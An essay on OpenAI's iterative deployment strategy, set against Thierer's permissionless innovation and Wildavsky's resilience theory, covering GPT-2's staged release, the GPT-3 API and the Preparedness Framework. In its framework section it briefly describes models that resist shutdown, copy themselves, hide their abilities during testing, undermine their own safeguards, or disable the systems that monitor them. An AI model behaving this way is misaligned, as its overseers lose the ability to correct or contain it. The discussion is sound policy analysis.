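# OpenAI's iterative deployment and the doctrine of permissionless innovation

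## What permissionless innovation and iterative deployment mean

Permissionless innovation is the doctrine that people should be allowed to try new technologies without prior approval, and that society should deal with harms as they appear. It grew out of American arguments over how governments should treat the internet, and later drones, driverless cars and home genetic tests. Iterative deployment is the name OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives to its practice of releasing successive AI systems gradually and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Both rest on the belief that people learn more about what can go wrong with a technology by using it than by trying to foresee every danger.

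### Thierer's doctrine

Nobody seems to know who coined the phrase "permissionless innovation". People sometimes credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral, who once said that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. Adam Thierer, the American policy analyst who built a doctrine on the phrase, doubts that Hopper ever used it. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a talk he posted on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he also pointed out that her remark may have been about bosses and teachers as much as government officials.

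In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016; first edition 2014), Thierer starts from what he calls the "permission question", which is whether the creators of a new technology must seek the blessing of public officials before they develop and deploy it. He answers that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". His definition lets officials step in beforehand if someone can make a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. Otherwise the invention goes ahead, and any problems can be dealt with when they appear.

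The doctrine sets a default for cases where nobody has proved anything, so it is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. Thierer puts that burden on those who want to restrict innovation. They need evidence of concrete harm, and an imagined worst case does not count. They should also weigh the losses the restriction itself would cause, including products that would never be built. His argument rests on a large empirical claim, that innovation does more than anything else to determine human well-being in the long run. A reader who doubts that claim will see less harm in delay than Thierer does.

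Thierer's main example is the internet. Until the early 1990s the US government barred commercial use of it, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending e-mail for profit over its forerunner, the ARPAnet, was illegal. The Clinton administration then opened the network to business. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and in 1997 the administration declared that the private sector should lead. Thierer credits these choices with the boom that followed. The example fits his doctrine a little awkwardly, since Section 230 removed some of the liability he otherwise relies on to correct mistakes. He replies that the law should target the users who cause trouble and leave the platform alone.

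For most products, though, the scheme relies mainly on liability. Under tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, a firm does not need permission to sell something dangerous, but it must pay for the damage if a court finds it at fault or otherwise liable. That prospect gives it a reason to make the product safer. Thierer adds contract law, property law and the power of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to punish unfair or deceptive practices. He repeatedly denies that this amounts to anarchy.

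He also accepts that trial and error is sometimes the wrong method, and he doesn't object to governments restricting uranium and bazookas. He thinks precaution makes sense for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and generally not for harms that are improbable, intangible, distant, reversible or trivial. Many feared harms have features from both lists. The obvious hard case is a disaster that would be catastrophic and irreversible, but whose date and probability nobody can estimate.

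Thierer has been inconsistent about how these criteria combine. When he applied the doctrine to AI in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he joined them with "or" and judged that autonomous weapons already met the test, while the vast majority of AI technologies did not. In the *Weekend Interview* with the R Street Institute, the Washington think tank where he now works, he joined them with "and". The exception could cover a remote catastrophe if the criteria are joined with "or", but it covers very little if they are joined with "and".

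### The precautionary principle

The opposing default is the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a new technology is acceptably safe before it is allowed. Thierer describes a harsher version, in which they must prove that it will cause no harm to individuals, groups or even cultural norms, a standard that hardly any technology could meet.

Supporters of the precautionary principle tend to state it more mildly. Participants at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, agreed that where an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who defend precaution in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, describe it as considering future harms and acting before full certainty arrives. Under these wordings, uncertainty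 is no excuse for doing nothing, but nobody has to prove that an activity is harmless. Thierer himself concedes that the principle has many versions, and that neither camp has an agreed definition of technological harm.

A better objection applies to the mild versions too. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky complain that the principle assumes what its supporters should have to prove, that a ban will do more for health than the alternatives. Bans can also harm people. If regulators delay a medicine for two years, the patients it would have helped go without it during that time.

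### Anticipation, resilience and trial without error

Thierer takes much of his case for learning by error from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) defended an earlier article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". It was a bad time to do so, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had overheated and released radioactive gas.

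Wildavsky argued that if a society allows no trials without guarantees against error, nobody can do anything new, because nobody can know beforehand how something new will turn out. A cautious reader might accept that loss of progress, but Wildavsky also argued that the rule would keep society from learning how to reduce the risks it already has. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers remove the faults as they gain experience. With fewer trials, they have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults stay in the things people already use.

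He also argued that only large organisations can afford to prove that no harm will occur, because a developer has to rule out one hypothetical after another. Small competitors drop out, and everyone comes to depend on a few big systems and a uniform response to trouble, so an unexpected event is more likely to be a catastrophe.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky turned this into a general theory with two strategies. The chapter "Anticipation Versus Resilience" defines anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. His example is forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", and his example is a drug industry able to invent treatments for diseases that nobody foresaw. Resilience requires spare wealth, knowledge and organisation,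 as well as the practice people get when they "sample the unknown in small doses".

Wildavsky wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience. In the 1979 letter, he favoured guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and countering the rest as they arose. In the book, he argued that anticipation was the better strategy only under strict conditions, which he listed as "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, gives a more usable version of the rule. It favours anticipation when we can predict a change well and know what to do about it, and resilience when either kind of knowledge is poor, because preventive measures may then do more harm than good.

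In an earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a world so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and end in catastrophe. People there would need to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". This makes the test whether people would survive being wrong, rather than how much they know, which is the test in 1988. The two tests conflict when a danger is both unpredictable and unrecoverable. The 1988 test favors learning from mistakes, because nobody knows enough to prevent the danger well, but the 1978 test favors prevention, because nobody would survive to learn from it. I doubt that anything in Wildavsky's theory resolves this.

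Short also argued that backups and rival suppliers protect a system only if they fail independently, and that the parts of complex, tightly coupled systems often fail together. The theory also measures total benefits, with little account of who suffers from whose errors.

Short's review also reveals a disagreement between Wildavsky and Thierer. Thierer lists strict liability, under which a firm pays for injuries even if it was not careless, among the remedies that leave innovators free. Wildavsky thought strict liability had spoiled tort law by making it anticipatory, because firms that fear ruinous suits keep new products off the market. So a penalty imposed after an injury can still restrain firms beforehand. Short worried instead that tort law had done little to deter companies from causing injuries that stay hidden for years.

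### What releasing a model involves

How much anyone can learn from an AI error depends partly on how the developer released the model. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. The developer can let people use the model without giving them the weights, or it can release the weights themselves.

With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Users send requests through a website or app, or other companies' software sends them through a programming interface, and only the answers are returned. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, block some requests, close accounts, and replace the model with a corrected one or withdraw it. With published weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, which can remove the refusals that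 the developer trained into it. If someone discovers a serious fault, the developer can release a better version but cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

Hosted access lets a developer withdraw a model after release, but withdrawal doesn't reverse the effects the model has already had. For example, it doesn't undo fraud that someone has committed with the model or erase dangerous instructions that a user has saved.

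Developers can also release systems gradually. In a staged release, a developer publishes one system in steps, by model size or by group of users, and reviews the results between steps. Iterative deployment covers a succession of systems, with lessons from one model shaping the next. Before any release, the developer's own staff may already be using the model. This is known as internal deployment, and it can expose the company and others to the model's faults even without a public release.

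A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, nobody outside the company may use it until certain protections are in place. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules first published in December 2023. A threshold is a form of what Wildavsky called anticipation, because somebody has to name the danger in advance, find a way to measure it, and know which safeguards would help.

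### Three questions for comparing a country with a company

Thierer objects to precautions that government officials mandate and enforce. He says precaution by families, businesses and other organisations may be "far more wise", because each can fit it to its own circumstances. A firm can therefore refuse to ship its own product without violating his doctrine. Three questions help compare a national policy with a company's internal one: who must give permission, who bears the burden of proof, and when people correct errors.

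Take a product from Thierer's book, the $99 home genetic test sold by the company 23andMe. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, ordered the company to stop marketing the kit's health information, and later let it back on the market with limited results. In simplified form, the two defaults would treat such a kit like this:

| Question | Permissionless innovation | Precautionary principle |
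|---|---|---|
| Who must give permission? | No public official | The regulator, before sale |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Those who want to stop sales must show serious harm | The company must show that the kit is acceptably safe |
| When do people correct errors? | Mostly after sale, through lawsuits, recalls and consumer-protection cases | Mostly before sale, by changing the kit or holding it back |

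Now suppose the kit wrongly tells some customers that they carry a dangerous gene. Under permissionless innovation, the first to find out can sue, and the company has a strong reason to fix the test, but others may already have had needless treatment. Under the precautionary principle, a reviewer might catch the fault before anyone buys a kit. But during the review, people whose real risks the test would have found go without a warning, and they will probably never know it and have nobody to sue.

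Within the company, the same questions have different answers. Permission comes from a manager or the board. The company can place the burden of proof on the scientist who wants to wait or on the product team that wants to sell. It might test the kit on 500 volunteers and fix any problems before offering it to the public. It can do all this in a country that requires no approval, so a strict company policy can coexist with a permissive national one. Unlike a regulator, the company profits from the sale and can change its own rule unless a law or contract binds it, which affects all three answers.

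## How gradual release became OpenAI's stated safety strategy

In its first statement of strategy, the 2018 Charter, OpenAI treated safety as a reason to publish less. It still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first. The Charter does not mention learning from users, and OpenAI had few at the time because it did not yet sell a product.

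### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI acted on that expectation within a year. On February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue for several coherent paragraphs, but even on familiar topics only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

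In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It gave researchers a much smaller version to experiment with. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other laboratories could reproduce the work, but believed that withholding the model would limit who did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what they ought to publish. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, without committing to release anything more.

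In an update to the same web page in May, OpenAI announced its plan for further releases and first used the term "staged release" for GPT-2. Between stages, selected partners would study the largest versions. MIT Technology Review reported that August that OpenAI had "revised its stance".

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
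| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million. These are its later counts.)

In deciding on the May release, OpenAI judged the second model riskier than the first but much less risky than the full one. It also considered how soon others would publish a similar model, and thought many groups could already train one of that size.

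By August OpenAI had more evidence. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of GPT-2's better samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. Software for detecting machine-written text had an accuracy in the low-to-mid 90% range, and OpenAI thought a useful detector would need at least 99.9%. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and two other teams had explicitly copied the staged approach. OpenAI expected to release the full model within a few months, but said a partner's findings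 or malicious use of the August version could change this.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on November 5, 2019, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* reported the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version, so the last step seemed to add little danger. The least reassuring result came from a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, which had retrained GPT-2 on extremist writings and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, and the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

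That finding is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had published the weights of the three smaller models and couldn't watch what anyone did with them. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. By November other groups had also released larger models, so OpenAI had little to protect by waiting. It said it was completing the process partly to give other developers a test case.

People disagreed about this from the first week. Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had overstated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, agreed that misuse was a concern but still called on OpenAI to publish the model. The day after the announcement, the teaching and research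 group fast.ai posted *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Its writer was undecided but argued for release because so few people had made that case carefully.

The Gradient also published the opposite view. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI released the full model nine months later.

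*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, later criticized letting developers choose who tests their models. It describes a small first release as a way to allow time for testing and for society to adapt. But if a developer decides who gets early access, testers may fear losing it if they report unflattering results, so the report proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose them. OpenAI had picked its own partners for GPT-2, and although they published unflattering findings, nobody outside the company could have stopped the next stage of release.

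### GPT-3 and the lessons of 2022

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, differently. In June 2020 it gave other companies hosted access through a programming interface, or API. OpenAI said that selling access would pay for its research, that large models were too expensive for most small businesses to run themselves, and that an API would let it respond to misuse more easily.

The third reason contained a new argument about safety, which was that OpenAI could not predict what people would do with its models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes the company as saying it was therefore "inherently safer" to offer them through an API and widen access over time. OpenAI would cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns. It could reverse each expansion of access to a larger group of GPT-3 customers, whereas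 it could never take back the successively larger versions of GPT-2 it had released.

Offering the model through an API was both the safer method and the one that made money. A Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) noted that OpenAI had once called a text generator too dangerous to release and was now telling companies, "Pay us to put it to work in your business." Safety and revenue both favoured the API, so the announcement doesn't show which weighed more.

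Hosted access protects people only while the weights remain private. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, offered hosted access first and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman adds that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so a brief pause between stages may be too short to learn much.

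In March 2022 OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which drew on two years of running the API. Its first author, Miles Brundage, had also helped to write the GPT-2 announcement. The paper claimed that deployment had improved OpenAI's understanding of safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone". It described an approach based on "continuous iteration": analyse the risks beforehand, start with a small group of users, pilot new uses, watch what people do, and review incidents afterwards.

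OpenAI's early rules and monitoring focused on dangers it had foreseen, above all political disinformation. It then caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 in other ways, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these misuses and had not expected others to be so common. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected propagandists to generate long articles. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger.

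This is good evidence that OpenAI's forecasts were incomplete, but poor evidence that disinformation was rare, because spammers are easier to catch than propagandists who take care to look like ordinary customers. OpenAI published no incident statistics with the post, although it said it was looking for ways to share some. It learned the lesson about long answers by working with a small number of customers, so that lesson also shows what small trials can teach. OpenAI compared its results with those of "a more hands-off approach", which leaves open whether a longer period of testing before release would have done as well.

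OpenAI acknowledged some errors. It had filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it thought of the model as an internal research project when building it. It had also been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. Both faults fit Wildavsky's account of first models, but they also exposed some people to harmful output that OpenAI could have prevented.

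### ChatGPT and the statements of 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview" and described it as the latest step in its iterative deployment of AI systems. GPT-3 had started as a private beta limited to invited users, but anyone in a supported country could sign up for ChatGPT on the first day. OpenAI had already dropped the waiting list for its API, saying it had become more confident that it could detect misuse. The ChatGPT preview was open to millions of people, far more than the small trials that had produced many of the lessons of 2022.

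In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied the argument to society as a whole in an essay called "Planning for AGI and beyond". He argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people, institutions and lawmakers would have time to understand the technology and adjust. Releasing successive systems would provide that time and let OpenAI learn as it went. He also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted.

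Before this, OpenAI had mostly defended gradual release as a way for developers to learn about their models. Altman added that it was a way for everyone else to learn about AI. The two arguments can conflict, because a hidden flaw might be easiest to study with 500 volunteers, but a release that small wouldn't prepare a country's schools for chatbots.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) combined the two arguments. It states the first most plainly, saying that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". However much OpenAI tested, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its systems. So it would release them, with substantial safeguards, to "a steadily broadening group of people", and build further protections against the abuse it saw. OpenAI also stressed that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4, its newest model, safer before release, and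 that later models might need longer.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI systems would leap from toy problems to changing the world. It argued that people who expect such a leap can only practise for it, by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and gave its handling of GPT-2 as its example. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe, and said this was why it had adopted iterative deployment.

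OpenAI seems to have edited this passage after publishing it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version in which OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The later wording, "initially didn't release", is more accurate but weakens the example. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, which looks much like the gradual approach the example was meant to contrast with.

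Altman returned to the story in *Our principles* (April 2026). He called the nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He added that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy.

Brundage, who had left his post as OpenAI's head of policy research by 2025, rejected the first of these accounts within days. Nolan reported that he wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage wrote that "none of it" was motivated by a belief in sudden AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* adds that he thought the caution suited what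 people knew at the time. He also feared that the new history would shift the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to delay a release.

Brundage was defending his own work, and OpenAI was defending a strategy that suited its business, so the documents from 2019 are a better guide than either. They support Brundage's account of the motive. The February announcement is about fake news, impersonation and spam, and none of its arguments depends on AGI arriving suddenly. In May OpenAI compared the risks of models of different sizes and placed the middle one between the smaller and larger ones, as someone who expected continuous progress would. In August it wrote that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time".

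OpenAI's 2025 account is right that the GPT-2 release was partly a rehearsal. In February 2019 OpenAI called it an experiment that might help researchers decide what to publish in future, and in November it hoped the test case would be useful to "developers of future powerful models". But people can rehearse for a gradual danger as well as a sudden one.

The sequence of events partly supports Altman on the word "discovering". When OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 in February, it announced no further stages. Three months later it had a plan to release larger versions, and by November it was referring to its "original staged release plan", which made the process sound more settled than it had in February. Brundage's description fits OpenAI's eventual practice better than its initial announcement.

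GPT-2 also differed from the later strategy in where the lessons came from. OpenAI learned most about the full model from research partners, who surveyed readers and retrained the model before its public release. From ordinary use of the smaller versions, OpenAI learned mainly that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In Wildavsky's terms, this was largely anticipation. With the API, the main lessons came from customers, many of whom did things that nobody had thought to test. It is therefore fair to say that GPT-2 "foreshadowed" iterative deployment, but it would go too far to say that OpenAI was already practising it in full.

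No wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed, so the worry was wrong as a prediction. It may still have been reasonable, because in February 2019 nobody had run the studies that later reassured OpenAI. Mowshowitz argues that the concern looks silly only in hindsight, and that iterative deployment is meant to test such a fear while the developer can still turn the model off. Although the argument is sound, GPT-2 is an awkward case for it, because OpenAI could only have cancelled the next stage, not turned off weights that people had already downloaded.

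OpenAI had described the GPT-2 release more favourably only a year before it called its caution over the model outsized. In a 2024 comment to the US government on models with published weights, OpenAI wrote that it had gained the confidence to release GPT-2's full weights openly, which is close to Brundage's account.

### Whether OpenAI drew on permissionless innovation

None of these OpenAI statements cites Thierer or Wildavsky or uses the phrase "permissionless innovation", and no staff member is known to have said that the doctrine shaped the strategy. The available evidence therefore shows only that the two are similar. Company blog posts rarely name their intellectual sources, however, so the lack of citations doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI had read Thierer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz featured him and his argument on its website, so the idea was known among people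 who fund start-ups.

The comparison is also imperfect. Thierer warns that the precautionary principle would bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. OpenAI argues that release makes the systems themselves safer, which is closer to Wildavsky than to Thierer. Altman even named one of his 2026 principles "Resilience", and his example, broad defences against new pathogens, is much like Wildavsky's drug industry that can treat diseases nobody foresaw. But OpenAI also wrote in April 2023 that regulation was needed to ensure that developers adopt rigorous safety evaluations. And Altman wrote in 2026 that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in, whereas Thierer would start by allowing release and add limits if evidence of harm appeared.

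In 2019, OpenAI named cybersecurity and biotechnology among its precedents, as fields with long debates about when to publish dangerous findings. In computer security, "responsible disclosure" means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes later, so the maker has time to fix it. This tradition explains OpenAI's delay and its use of selected partners, but not its later belief that release is itself a source of safety, since security researchers publish flaws that already exist in other people's products.

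Ordinary software practice is the most likely source of that belief. Private betas, waiting lists, limits on how fast customers can send requests and reviews after an incident all appear in the 2022 lessons, and web companies had used them for years. A web company can learn from its users because it can repair its product overnight. The same was largely true of OpenAI once it ran GPT-3 on its own computers.

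Start-up culture had offered a similar lesson. Before he turned to OpenAI full time in 2019, Altman ran Y Combinator, an investor in young companies that tells founders to launch early and talk to their users. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on OpenAI's board for about five years until 2023 and popularised the word "blitzscaling" for growing a company very quickly. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to his book *Superagency*, Hoffman recalls how people once feared the printing press, the telephone and the car. The book contrasts iterative deployment with the precautionary principle, and Jorge Arango's (2025) review sums up its practical advice as "mindful iterative deployment". OpenAI's own statements leave out this contrast, and Hoffman drew it after he had left the board and long after OpenAI had settled on its strategy.

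Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, moved towards Thierer's position after reflecting on GPT-2 and on years of policy work, and he credits no doctrine for his views. He had left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic by 2024, when he wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison, that people who imagine future risks often don't know when or on what scale they will occur. He called this "a big problem" when they use those risks to justify policies now. In a longer extract, *GPT2 five years on*, he opposes proposals to license AI developers, noting that the US nuclear regulator appears to have discouraged reactor building. He still endorses the 2019 recommendation that governments should monitor what AI systems can do.

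## What the Preparedness Framework requires before a release

In 2019, OpenAI had no written rules about what would stop the next stage of the GPT-2 release. In December 2023, it adopted the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which opens by crediting iterative deployment with improving the company's safety procedures, then sets out which test results would block a release. OpenAI replaced it with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on April 15, 2025.

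The second version still seems to be in force. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, after finding that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the highest threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a rewrite already under way, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, still used the 2025 definitions. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it thought developers should have to write before continuing a major training run.

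### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms, such as ordinary fraud, under other policies.

OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, including research that improves the system itself. An ability must pass five tests to join this list. It must have a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". This last test is close to Thierer's exception for irreversible catastrophes,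 and to the errors that Wildavsky and Weiner thought a society could not recover from.

A danger that nobody knows how to measure cannot join the main list, however bad it would be. OpenAI keeps a second list for dangers that fail one of the five criteria but still worry it, and studies them without setting thresholds. This list includes nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that hide their abilities during testing, and models that work to undermine their own safeguards. If OpenAI finds that a model with High or Critical abilities is working to undermine its safeguards, the company must show that they would hold anyway.

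### High and Critical

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. "Counterfactual" means beyond what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats a textbook would not count.

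A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new pathogen as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones. It is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish "without human intervention". Unlike High models, which make existing dangers much worse, Critical models create dangers "with no ready precedent".

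OpenAI can leave most safeguards for a model with High capability until release because the main danger comes from people who would misuse it. A person planning a poisoning can't ask the model for help while it stays inside the company. Someone could still steal the weights, so OpenAI also requires strong security during development.

OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model, because such a model could cause a catastrophe without being released. A thief or a malicious employee could misuse it, or it could cause harm on its own if it were misaligned. For example, a model with Critical hacking capabilities might break into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and one with Critical AI research capabilities might improve AI faster than the company could oversee.

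In all three categories, reaching Critical requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 version doesn't specify any. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. However, it designated Astra as Critical before updating the framework, and described the safeguards in blog posts.

The requirements for a model rated High also differ by category. Biology requires security controls and safeguards against misuse before external release. Cybersecurity adds safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, because a model skilled at hacking might disable the systems that contain and monitor it. AI self-improvement requires only the security controls. OpenAI could therefore sell a model that greatly sped up AI research without adding any safeguards against misuse, provided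 the model stayed below High in the other two categories.

### From test results to a decision

The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to major new agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. It applies again if OpenAI changes how people can use an existing model, for instance by publishing its weights.

Staff begin with automated tests and decide beforehand what score on each would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to releasing it, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, since attackers may get around the released model's refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users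 may later find better ways to draw them out.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on safeguards. They list the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk. To show that a model is safe from misuse, they can argue that attackers can't get dangerous help from it, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. OpenAI lists "iterated deployment to wider user groups", with monitoring for abuse, among the safeguards that could support the argument about access, so gradual release can help satisfy the framework, even though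 the framework can also stop it.

The Safety Advisory Group may then recommend releasing the model, gathering more evidence, strengthening the safeguards or narrowing the release. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

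The burden of proof shifts once the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold. Before then, someone has to find evidence that the model is dangerous. Afterward, those who want to release it have to show that the safeguards are good enough.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked dangers | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
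| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| What blocks release | A risk score of High or Critical with safeguards in place | High capability without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| What blocks further development | A risk score of Critical with safeguards in place | Critical capability without sufficient safeguards |
| Tests during development | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles, among other times | At a chosen point, if forecasts suggest a severe risk |
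| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly | No longer a priority |

The most important change was to how OpenAI judges safeguards. Under the 2023 rules, staff ran the same tests with and without the safeguards, and OpenAI could release the model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed". One problem is that some protections, such as identity checks and account bans, work outside the model and hardly affect its score on a biology test. Staff now rate the model without its safeguards and assess each safeguard separately.

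AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure "more sensible" but criticizes OpenAI for generally not stating how much assurance the safeguards must provide. That criticism seems right. The new test is better than the poor one it replaced, but it no longer has a pass mark.

OpenAI also dropped the persuasion category, the change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of their Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In 2023, a model was Critical in this category if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI now argues that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still forbids some political uses of its products and investigates influence operations.

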